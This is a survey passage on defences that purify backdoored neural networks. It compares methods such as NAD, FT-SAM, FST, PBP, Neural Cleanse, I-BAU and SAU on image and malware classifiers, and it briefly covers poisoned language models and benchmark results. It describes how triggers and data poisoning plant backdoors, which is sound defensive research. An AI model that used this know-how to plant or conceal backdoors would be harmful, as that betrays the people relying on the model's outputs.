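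With 5% of the clean data, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. The average ASR was 37.4% after plain fine-tuning and 67.0% after Fine-Pruning. With 1% of the data, NAD lowered the average ASR only to 35.9%. NAD also withstood a simple adaptive attack that placed the trigger in the centre of the image, where the objects usually are. For the strongest version of this trigger, the ASR was 90.8% after fine-tuning and 5.8% after NAD.

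Li and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do, so the results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. They suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level, but this needs some care, since a value of 50,000 reduced it by more than half. If training runs too long, the student can also start to copy what remains of the backdoor in the teacher. Stopping after about five epochs avoided this.

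Researchers who proposed competing defences got weaker results from NAD. In the ten-attack comparison by Zhu and colleagues, it left an average ASR of 23.7%, with 55.0% for Blended and 75.5% for LF. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) also found that it left a noticeable ASR and lowered accuracy. Their version, described in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, matches the relationships among attention maps as well as the maps themselves.

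### Raising and lowering the learning rate

Fine-tuning with a high learning rate removes backdoors quickly but damages ordinary performance, while a low rate preserves performance but removes backdoors slowly. Super-fine-tuning, developed by Sha and colleagues, alternates between the two. For about ten epochs, the rate repeatedly climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1 and drops back to 0.0003. The peak is then lowered to 0.001, which lets the network recover accuracy and limits overfitting. The method uses the ordinary classification loss throughout.

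On CIFAR-10, this lowered the success rate of the Blended attack from 99.7% to 8.2%, with 93.7% accuracy on clean data. It took 0.089 hours on one GPU. On CIFAR-100, removing a BadNets backdoor took 0.147 hours, compared with 0.997 hours for Neural Cleanse, an older method that tries to reconstruct the trigger.

These tests used the whole training set in clean form, which few defenders have. With 20% of it, the ASR of the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 was 4.4%, but with 10% it was 95.4%. Sha and colleagues found that raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 solved this problem in almost all cases. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, the higher rate reduced the ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A defender without the trigger could measure only the accuracy, and so would have good reason to keep the lower rate, which leaves the backdoor in place.

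### Moving the largest weights

Zhu and colleagues observed that backdoor neurons tend to have unusually large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, aims fine-tuning at those weights by means of sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after small changes. The objective is

$$\min_{w} \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon \rVert_2 \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon), \qquad T_w = \mathrm{diag}(|w_1|, \ldots, |w_d|),$$

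where $L$ is the loss on clean data, $\epsilon$ is a change to the $d$ weights, and $\rho$ limits its size. Because $T_w$ contains the sizes of the weights, large weights may change more than small ones. For each batch of images, the method estimates the most damaging change and then updates the original weights with the gradient at the damaged ones:

$$\epsilon = \rho\, \frac{T_w^2 \nabla L(w)}{\lVert T_w \nabla L(w) \rVert_2}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w+\epsilon)$$

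Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. If two weights, 2.0 and 0.1, both have a gradient of 0.01 and $\rho$ is 0.5, the temporary change is about 1.0 for the large weight, or half its size, and 0.0025 for the small one, or only 2.5%. After this change, clean images that the network had classified easily produce errors, and the resulting gradients are larger for the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning lacks these larger gradients. The method needs a second gradient calculation at every step.

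With 5% of the clean data, FT-SAM lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) of ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%, with none above 4.9%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1%, mainly because fine-tuning repaired the damage that two of the attacks had done to ordinary performance. Later tests by Dunnett and colleagues also found a low ASR, but with only two images per class, FT-SAM reduced clean accuracy by about a fifth.

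### Turning the last layer away from its old weights

If triggered and clean images share features, a defence has to change those features. Min and colleagues first tried two simple methods, which both replace the last layer's weights with random ones so that the network makes large errors again. One method then trains the whole network, while the other keeps the random last layer fixed and trains only the layers before it. The table gives averages over four attacks at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%.

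| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Retrain the last layer only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Random last layer, train everything | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Random last layer, train only the earlier layers | 91.8% | 15.1% |

Keeping the random layer fixed forces the features to change, but it lowers accuracy and does not always work. One attack, whose poisoned images carry correct labels, still had an ASR of 65.0% at 1% poisoning. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) therefore trains the whole network from a random last layer and adds a penalty for returning to the old one:

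$$\min_{\theta, w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(w;\phi(\theta;x)),\, y)\big] + \alpha \langle w, w^{\mathrm{ori}} \rangle \quad \text{subject to } \lVert w \rVert_2 = \lVert w^{\mathrm{ori}} \rVert_2$$

The function $\phi$ computes the features with weights $\theta$, $w$ is the new last layer, and $w^{\mathrm{ori}}$ is the backdoored one. If the old layer had only two weights, (3, 4), the inner product $\langle w, w^{\mathrm{ori}} \rangle$ would be 25 for an identical new layer, 0 for a perpendicular one, (4, −3), and −25 for the opposite one, (−3, −4). Penalizing this product turns the last layer away from its old direction, so the features have to change for the network to stay accurate. If the length of $w$ were not fixed, training could lower the penalty indefinitely by making the weights larger. Min and colleagues report that 10 epochs are enough and that the method works with as few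 as 50 clean images.

In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) reran FST on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for their own method. On ResNet-18, the ASR after FST was below 6% in 11 of 12 tests and 11.2% in the other. On the older VGG-19, the Blended attack still had an ASR of 24% to 29%, probably because VGG-19 ends in several layers where ResNet-18 has one, so turning only the final layer changes less.

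### Malware classifiers

PBP (post-training backdoor purification) is mainly a defence for networks that classify programs as malicious or harmless. The attacker poisons the training data, without changing any labels, so that malware containing a trigger passes as harmless. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the trigger shifts the activations of certain neurons in a backdoored network, and that the shift grows from layer to layer. The same trigger causes little shift in a clean network.

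The defender has no triggered samples with which to observe this. But many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs and store a running mean and variance of everything they received in training, including the poisoned samples. PBP uses these records in two stages:

1. It trains a new network from scratch on the clean data. The loss is $L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{align}}$, where the second term measures how far the mean and variance in each layer are from those of the backdoored network. The new network is too poor to use, because there is so little data. Its purpose is to reveal which weights matter most for reproducing the old activations. PBP puts the 5% with the largest gradients in each layer on a list of suspects.
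2. It adds random noise to the backdoored network and fine-tunes it. In every second epoch, it also makes an update with the sign reversed for the suspects:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m \odot \nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if weight } i \text{ is a suspect} \\ \phantom{-}1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.2, an ordinary weight decreases by 0.02 and a suspect weight increases by 0.02. This reverses training for the suspect weights while the rest of the network trains normally. Reversing them at every update would harm the ordinary task, so PBP alternates between reversed and normal updates.

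Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that protects one family of Android malware. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) when the defender had 1% of the training data (983 apps).

| Share of training data poisoned | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | FST | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.5% / 82.9% | 98.6% / 79.9% | 98.6% / 52.0% | 91.3% / 2.9% |
| 1% | 98.6% / 86.6% | 98.7% / 83.8% | 98.7% / 88.4% | 92.9% / 0.7% |
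| 2% | 98.6% / 99.0% | 98.7% / 99.4% | 98.6% / 69.5% | 94.0% / 4.0% |
| 5% | 98.7% / 99.0% | 98.7% / 100% | 98.6% / 100% | 95.7% / 0.8% |

PBP is the only one of these methods that works, but its loss of accuracy is more serious than it looks. About 90% of the apps are harmless, so a classifier that called every app harmless would score 90%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to harmless apps that the purified network labels as malware. If that explains the whole 7-point drop in the first row, the network now flags an extra 8% of harmless apps, which would make it hard to use. With 10% of the data, PBP's accuracy stayed near 97% and the ASR was between 0.9% and 13.3%. FST also did well in that setting when the attacker had poisoned 2% or 5% of the data, but not at lower rates.

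A second attack, on Windows programs, was much harder to remove. Even with 10% of the data, PBP left an ASR of 15% to 18% and lowered accuracy from 99% to about 96.5%, while every other method left an ASR above 99%. The ASR is misleading here because the trigger consists of feature values typical of harmless programs, and even a network trained on entirely clean data labelled 70.2% of triggered malware as harmless. The ASR after PBP was well below that figure, so PBP must have done more than remove a backdoor. It probably also made the network more likely to label any program as malicious, which would be consistent with the false alarms.

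The choice of clean data matters as well as the amount. PBP left an ASR of 100% when the Android fine-tuning set included only three malware families, but 0.6% when it included about 30.

### Clean data, computing time and settings

All five methods have been tested against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. Each method's inventors reported the accuracy and ASR figures below, except those for FST, which come from the rerun by Nguyen and colleagues. The attacker poisoned 5% of the images in the tests of FST and PBP and 10% in the others. The second column gives the smallest amount of clean data with which the inventors report good results on any task.

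| Method | Clean data | Computing | Clean accuracy after | ASR after | Main sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 5% of the training set | About 10 epochs for the teacher and 5 to 10 for the student | 81.7% (from 85.0%) | 4.0% | $\beta$, and when to stop |
| Super-fine-tuning | 20%, or 10% with a higher peak rate | 0.089 hours on one processor | 93.7% | 8.2% | Peak learning rate |
| FT-SAM | 5% | Two gradient calculations per step | 92.4% (from 93.4%) | 4.9% | Very small clean sets |
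| FST | 50 images | 10 epochs | 92.4% (from 94.9%) | 11.2% | Network design |
| PBP | 1% | A new network, then fine-tuning | 91.6% (from 94.9%) | 4.7% | Amount of noise, make-up of the clean data |

The differences in ASR are too small to rank the methods, given that the networks and poisoning rates differ. The methods also vary in how much clean data they need, by enough to matter, especially for a federated server. Fenaux and colleagues allow such a server a clean set of about 1–4% of the training data. That would be enough for FST or PBP, according to the papers that introduced them, but not for super-fine-tuning. It would probably be enough for FT-SAM too, which still worked well with 10 images per class in tests by Dunnett and colleagues.

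## Reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it

Fine-tuning on clean images has little effect on many backdoors because none of the images contains the trigger. A defender who had the trigger could add it to clean images, keep their correct labels and train the model to ignore it, which is the simplest form of backdoor unlearning. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed that a defender can often recover a usable trigger from the model itself. Later methods train the model to resist a wider range of patterns that might activate the backdoor, instead of looking for one fixed patch.

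### Searching for an abnormally small patch

For each class, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest patch that makes the network classify images of every other class as that class, then flags any class whose patch is unusually small. In a backdoored network, a patch the size of the trigger is enough for the attacker's target class, whereas a clean network usually requires a large change for any class.

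A patch has a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern replaces each pixel of an image $x$. For a class $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda |m|, \qquad x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is the error when the network $f$ should answer $y_t$, and $|m|$ is the size of the patch, the sum of the mask's values. A solid patch of 4 × 4 pixels has size 16. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch sends more than 99% of the images to $y_t$.

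After repeating this for every class, the defender has a list of sizes $s_1, \ldots, s_K$. Their typical spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), and each class gets an anomaly index:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_j\, \big|s_j - \mathrm{median}(s)\big|, \qquad \mathrm{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

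Suppose the patches for ten classes have sizes 62, 71, 58, 66, 14, 75, 69, 54, 80 and 64. The median is 65. The distances from it are 3, 6, 7, 1, 51, 10, 4, 11, 15 and 1, and their median is 6.5. The class with the patch of size 14 has an index of 51 / (1.4826 × 6.5) = 5.3, so the defender flags it. The next smallest patch, of size 54, has an index of 1.1.

The score relies on most classes having no backdoor. If an attacker targets seven of the ten classes, the patch sizes might be 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 64, 69 and 71. The median is now 16.5 and the MAD is 3, so the smallest patch has an index of 4.5 / 4.45 = 1.0. The three clean classes have very high indexes, but the method ignores unusually large patches, so it flags nothing.

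Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four with BadNets patches and two with "Trojan" backdoors, whose triggers the attacker designs to excite particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method also flagged 23 harmless classes in a face network with 1,283 people. Searching every class in that network took 5.2 hours on one GPU, or 1.3 hours when the search dropped unpromising classes early.

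### Retraining with the patch applied

To remove the backdoor, Wang, Yao and colleagues took a clean 10% of the original training data, added the recovered patch to a fifth of those images without changing their labels, and trained for one epoch. For PubFig, a small set of celebrity faces, they used all the training data. They also trained on the same images without the patch, which shows how much the patch contributes. The table gives clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) with the attacker's original trigger.

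| Network | No defence | Clean images only | Clean images and recovered patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% / 99.9% | 97.4% / 93.4% | 97.7% / 0.6% |
| German traffic signs | 96.5% / 97.4% | 92.0% / 95.7% | 92.9% / 0.1% |
| YouTube faces | 97.5% / 97.2% | 97.8% / 95.1% | 97.9% / 6.7% |
| PubFig faces | 95.7% / 97.0% | 97.7% / 93.3% | 97.4% / 6.1% |
| Trojan, square trigger | 70.8% / 99.9% | 79.5% / 10.9% | 79.2% / 3.7% |
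| Trojan, watermark trigger | 71.4% / 97.6% | 79.5% / 0% | 78.8% / 0% |

In the four BadNets networks, the patch accounts for almost all of the backdoor removal. The Trojan results are weaker evidence that the patch matters, because training on clean images alone nearly removed those backdoors.

The recovered patch doesn't have to match the original trigger exactly. For PubFig, its size was 171, compared with 576 for the attacker's trigger. For the square Trojan trigger, its size was 311 instead of 3,481, and it appeared in a different part of the image. This mismatch matters more for pruning. When Wang, Yao and colleagues used the recovered patch to choose 30% of the neurons to delete in one layer of that Trojan network, the patch's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender would have seen only the first figure and might have concluded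 that the backdoor was nearly gone.

### Triggers the search can miss

Larger triggers are harder to detect. On the traffic signs, Neural Cleanse no longer flagged a white square once it was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. Detection also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. The search still recovered the right patches, and retraining against the patches for all 43 classes lowered the average ASR to 2.83%. A cautious defender can therefore skip the anomaly test and retrain against the patches for every class. When nine separate triggers led to the same class, each search found only one, but three rounds of searching and retraining brought the ASR of all nine below 5%.

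The search can also find something other than a backdoor. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), it produced a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody had poisoned, and the patch it recovered for the aeroplane class of CIFAR-10 looked like an aeroplane. It also sometimes got stuck on a poor solution and missed simple patches. The paper proposes repairing the model first and using the repaired copy to guide the search. The survey *How Secure is Forgetting* (2025) describes a related method by Zhao and colleagues that makes the model unlearn the natural features of the suspected class before searching for the trigger.

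Some backdoors respond to a change in the image's style rather than to a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that existing searches assume a fixed pattern and so miss these backdoors. Even for patch triggers, results depend on the settings. The developers of Neural Cleanse report on the *Neural Cleanse* code page that wrong configurations have caused poor detection and removal in several cases, so a bad result in someone else's test may come from the configuration rather than the method.

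### Recovering a distribution of triggers

The patch search returns one pattern per class, although a backdoored model may respond to many. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, train small generator networks that turn random noise into a variety of triggers. Their method, BAERASER, has several generators for each class $y$, each with its own threshold $\epsilon_i$ between 0 and 1. Generator $G_i$ minimises

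$$L_R = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \epsilon_i - F(x+G_i(\delta))[y]\big) - \eta\, H_i\big(G_i(\delta);\delta'\big)\Big]$$

over $b$ clean images. Here $F(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the backdoored model assigns to class $y$, and $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are random noise. With a threshold of 0.8, a pattern that gives class $y$ a probability of 0.6 costs 0.2, and one that gives it 0.9 costs nothing. The term $H_i$ estimates how varied the patterns are, so subtracting it, with weight $\eta$, discourages the generator from producing the same pattern every time. BAERASER discards patterns that work on too few images, since a real trigger should work on nearly all of them.

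It then uses gradient ascent, or training in reverse. If $(x_c, y_c)$ is a clean image with its label and $(x_b, y_b)$ is an image with a recovered trigger and the attacker's label, the method minimises

$$L_U = \alpha\big[L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x_c, y_c) - L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x_b, y_b)\big] + \beta \sum_k \omega_k\, |\theta_k - \theta_{0,k}|$$

The minus sign means that training increases the error on the attacker's label. The last term penalises changes in each weight $\theta_k$ from its original value $\theta_{0,k}$, and $\omega_k$ measures how strongly the weight affects the error on clean images. If two weights both move by 0.1 and have $\omega$ values of 0.5 and 0.01, they add 0.05 and 0.001 to the penalty, before multiplication by $\beta$. Weights that hardly affect the error on clean images can therefore change much more freely during training.

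Liu, Fan and colleagues tested three attacks with three trigger sizes each, using 5% of the clean data. On two easy datasets of small grey images, one of digits and one of clothing, the average ASR ended near 1% and accuracy fell by less than a point. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 99.3% to 8.2% and accuracy from 83.9% to 74.7%. On CIFAR-100, the ASR fell to 7.7% and accuracy from 54.8% to 48.3%. They claim an average reduction in ASR of 98% with less than 5% lost accuracy, but the average reduction in their results is about 95 points. The accuracy claim holds only as an average over all four datasets, because accuracy fell so little on the easy ones.

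### Training against the worst perturbation

Neural Cleanse and BAERASER recover triggers first and train afterwards, although every change to the model can also change which patterns activate the backdoor. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combine the two tasks in one objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le C_\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

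The inner maximisation finds a perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $C_\delta$, that causes the most errors when added to all $n$ clean images. The outer minimisation changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model still gives the correct labels $y_i$. Like a trigger, the same perturbation has to work on every image, whereas ordinary adversarial training finds a separate one for each image. The search includes errors of any kind, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's label or assume that only a few classes have backdoors.

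Zeng and colleagues tried the obvious approach, alternating between finding a universal perturbation and training against it, 20 times on a BadNets backdoor. The ASR fell slowly and erratically, with large differences between runs. The usual way to find a universal perturbation is to add up the perturbations for single images, which can cancel each other out. The training step also treats the perturbation as fixed, which can give the wrong gradient if the search stopped before finding the worst one.

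Their method, I-BAU, corrects for the second problem. If $H(\delta,\theta)$ is the average loss in the objective, I-BAU updates the weights with

$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta,\theta) + \Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H(\delta,\theta)$$

where the second term allows for the way the perturbation would respond to new weights. As a toy example, let $H = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ and $\theta = 2$. The worst perturbation is $\delta = 2$, and the correct gradient is also 2. If the search stops early at $\delta = 1.5$, the first term alone gives 1.5. The worst $\delta$ changes one for one with $\theta$, so the second term is 1 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.5, and the total is correct. In a real network, I-BAU can only approximate this response.

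The table shows clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the images and the defender had 5,000 clean ones. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model predict the class after the true one.

| Attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.9% / 98.3% | 83.4% / 8.8% | 83.4% / 12.3% |
| Blended | 84.8% / 99.8% | 83.1% / 34.0% | 82.3% / 13.0% |
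| Smooth (a faint low-frequency pattern) | 85.3% / 99.2% | 83.7% / 46.9% | 83.5% / 18.3% |
| All-to-all | 86.4% / 85.0% | 85.4% / 82.9% | 80.3% / 10.5% |
| Seven triggers for seven classes | 86.0% / 98.4% | No trigger found | 77.4% / 13.0% |

I-BAU did slightly worse than Neural Cleanse on the simple patch but much better when many classes had backdoors. These results overstate its performance a little, because Zeng and colleagues stopped it when its accuracy had fallen to the level of the most effective rival, and a real defender would have no such guide. I-BAU took about 7 seconds to bring the ASR of a single-target attack below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU lowered the ASR of a Trojan watermark backdoor from nearly 100% to 4.0%, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 99.9%.

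### Perturbations that fool both models

I-BAU looks for one perturbation that works on every image, but some attacks use a different trigger for each image. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for a separate perturbation for each image. If the allowed perturbations include the trigger's changes, the share of images that some perturbation can make the model misclassify is at least as high as the ASR, so training against all such perturbations should weaken the backdoor. In the paper's Tiny ImageNet example, however, ordinary adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy, and the backdoor's strength went up and down during training.

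Much of that training is wasted, because most perturbations have nothing to do with the backdoor. Suppose a perturbed picture of a dog fools the model being purified:

| Backdoored model's answer | Purified model's answer | Could the backdoor have survived here? |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | Plane | Yes |
| Dog | Cat | No |
| Plane | Cat | No |

If a trigger worked on the backdoored model, it can still work on the purified one only if both give the same wrong answer. Wei and colleagues call a perturbed image that does this a shared adversarial example. Let $D_s$ be the clean images on which the trigger worked originally, $h_{\mathrm{bd}}$ the backdoored model and $h_\theta$ the purified one. Instead of the total adversarial risk, they use a smaller quantity:

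$$R_{\mathrm{sub}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\epsilon_i} \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}\big[h_\theta(x_i+\epsilon_i) = h_{\mathrm{bd}}(x_i+\epsilon_i) \ne y_i\big] & \text{if } x_i \in D_s \\ \mathbb{1}\big[h_\theta(x_i+\epsilon_i) \ne y_i\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sum covers the $N$ clean images outside the attacker's class. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The second case protects images on which the trigger never worked. A defender can't identify $D_s$ without the trigger, but if the attack almost always succeeds, the first case covers nearly every image.

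Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) searches for these shared examples and trains the purified model to classify them correctly, or at least differently from the backdoored model. The second option stops the attack but lets the model give another wrong answer. This may explain why SAU restored fewer correct labels than FT-SAM in Dunnett and colleagues' tests, even though its ASR was lower.

### What the model should answer instead

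These methods train the model to give answers other than the attacker's when a trigger is present. Suppose a triggered picture of a dog makes a ten-class model assign a probability of 0.97 to "plane" and 0.01 to "dog". A defender could, for example, train the model to give a uniform output, with a probability of 0.1 for each class.

| Target | Loss on the triggered picture | Lowest when | Main risk |
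|---|---|---|---|
| True label (Neural Cleanse, I-BAU) | $-\log p_{\mathrm{dog}}$ | The model is certain of "dog" | The model resists only patterns close to the recovered one |
| Uniform output | $-\frac{1}{10}\sum_k \log p_k$ | Each class has probability 0.1 | Triggered pictures get no useful answer |
| Raised loss (BAERASER) | $\log p_{\mathrm{plane}}$ | Never, since it has no lower limit | Training continues after the backdoor is gone and damages the ordinary task |
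| Correct or different (SAU) | A penalty if both models give the same wrong answer | The models differ or the purified one is right | Another wrong label |

Training towards the true label slows down by itself. The error signal for "dog" starts at 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and shrinks to 0.01 once the model assigns "dog" a probability of 0.99. If the defender instead raises the loss on "plane", the signal is only 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 while the backdoor is strong, and grows to 0.99 when the probability of "plane" has fallen to 0.01. This second method therefore changes the model most when the backdoor is nearly gone, unless the defender stops training or adds a penalty like BAERASER's.

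That penalty is hard to set without the trigger. For a Trojan backdoor on CIFAR-10, Liu, Fan and colleagues found that increasing the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ from 0.001 to 100 raised accuracy from 62.8% to 75.6%, but also raised the ASR from 4.4% to 30.4%. A defender choosing by accuracy alone would again pick the setting that leaves more of the backdoor. Still, raising the loss can remove more of the backdoor than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning with triggers from the same kind of generator left an average ASR of 45.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.2% for BAERASER, and also gave lower accuracy.

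*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports similar instability in CLIP, a larger model that matches images with text. Gradient ascent on images with the true trigger removed even a backdoor designed to resist removal, but longer training reduced clean accuracy. With a reconstructed trigger, ascent often removed the backdoor only with a substantial loss of accuracy.

### Unlearning poisoned examples instead of the trigger

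Researchers originally developed machine unlearning to meet requests to delete personal data. The aim is to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, with less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods can also undo poisoning. They poisoned image classifiers and language models with attacks that lower overall accuracy, attacks that cause chosen errors, and a new attack that adds Gaussian noise to training inputs. The methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning across all three types of attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and currently offer little benefit over retraining.

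This result doesn't directly apply to Neural Cleanse, I-BAU or SAU, which search for patterns that activate the backdoor and train the model to resist them. A general unlearning method is instead given a list of poisoned examples and has to remove their influence. BAERASER is closer to the methods that failed, since one of them, NegGrad+, also raises the loss on some data while preserving performance on the rest. But *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* presents the success of gradient ascent on CLIP as contradicting the earlier result. That success suggests that gradient ascent can work when the defender has the true trigger. In *MUBox* (2025), where the defender knew all the poisoned data, how well general methods worked varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings.

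Defenders also can't realistically expect to identify all the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, retraining without the identified examples failed even when the defender had found 80% of the poisoned data and the attacker had altered only 1% of the training set. In a set of 50,000 images, 100 poisoned images would remain, enough to plant the backdoor again. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the poisoned examples than to the rest, removed a BadNets backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned examples had been identified. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) made this method less sensitive to outliers and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

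Training against a recovered trigger also counters poisoned examples that the defender never found, so the defender doesn't need a complete list of them. The operator of a federated server may know which client's contribution to remove but not which trigger that client used, so the problem is more like the one Pawelczyk and colleagues studied.

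## Independent benchmarks of purification

Older purification methods tend to perform worse in independent benchmarks than in the papers that introduced them. These benchmarks also show how much good results depend on the dataset, the network and the settings.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early example, tests eight attacks without a defence and against each of nine defences. It uses four image datasets, five network designs and five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10% of the training images, which makes 8,000 combinations. Five of the defences purify a finished model: plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse and ANP. The other four need the poisoned training data. An extended *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and results for 11,492 combinations. Its team includes inventors of FT-SAM and SAU, so it is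 not an independent test of those two methods.

### What BackdoorBench found

Wu and colleagues concluded in 2022 that most defences weaken backdoors without much harm to clean accuracy, but their results support the claim about accuracy better than the claim about backdoors. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, most defences failed to remove the backdoors from two of the five networks, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19, where only ANP did well. Plain fine-tuning worked best on MobileNetV3. On DenseNet-161, Neural Cleanse and ANP removed the backdoor in most cases. The best method for one network may therefore not be the best for another.

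The 2024 version also gives each defence a single score, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which Zhu and colleagues had introduced with FT-SAM:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}$ are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy, written as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. If the ASR falls from 97% to 4% and clean accuracy from 94% to 92.1%, the score is (0.93 − 0.019 + 1) / 2 = 0.96.

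The score can mislead when the initial clean accuracy is low. Suppose a network for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, starts with a clean accuracy of 57% and an ASR of 99%. A defence that reduced both to almost zero would score about (0.99 − 0.57 + 1) / 2 = 0.71, although the network would be useless.

Most defences scored well against BadNets, but they scored low against Blended on all four datasets. Most defences' scores also fell sharply on Tiny ImageNet, the largest dataset, even though the scoring formula is lenient there. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers need to test defences on large datasets.

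Another measure was how many triggered images got the right label after the defence. On CIFAR-10, when a defence stopped the attack, the network usually gave the right label. This happened less often on datasets with more classes, and least often on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A network trained on it that no longer gives the attacker's label can still give any of 198 other wrong labels.

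### When more poisoning makes removal easier

After fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 first rose with the share of poisoned images, then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues explain this using LC, an attack in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly. Fine-tuning had almost nothing to correct, so it hardly changed how the neurons responded to the trigger. With 10% poisoned, the network classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the neurons much more. This fits the small gradients that Zhu and colleagues found during plain fine-tuning.

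LC may be a special case, though. It poisons only images from the attacker's chosen class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so at 10% poisoning every training image in that class carries the trigger and the network has no clean ones to learn from. That alone could explain the drop to 92%. An attacker who poisons images from every class doesn't have to damage clean accuracy in this way, and the Blended backdoor in Zhu and colleagues' experiment survived fine-tuning at 10% poisoning. Light poisoning is still the greater worry for a defender, because it takes less effort and Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning often fails against it.

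### Sensitivity to settings

In the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defence and tested the defences against BadNets and Blended backdoors on CIFAR-10. For NAD, a high weight on distillation severely reduced clean accuracy, while a low one left the Blended backdoor in place. The results of ANP and two other pruning methods depended very strongly on their pruning settings. I-BAU was much less sensitive to the setting tested, but it could still be sensitive to settings they didn't vary.

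If NAD lowers a model's accuracy too much, the defender can reduce the distillation weight until accuracy recovers, but without the trigger she can't tell whether the backdoor has also returned.

### NAD and I-BAU on harder datasets

The survey of 183 papers by Abad and colleagues suggests why these problems often go unnoticed. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training. Researchers had tested more than 73% of all the defences on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

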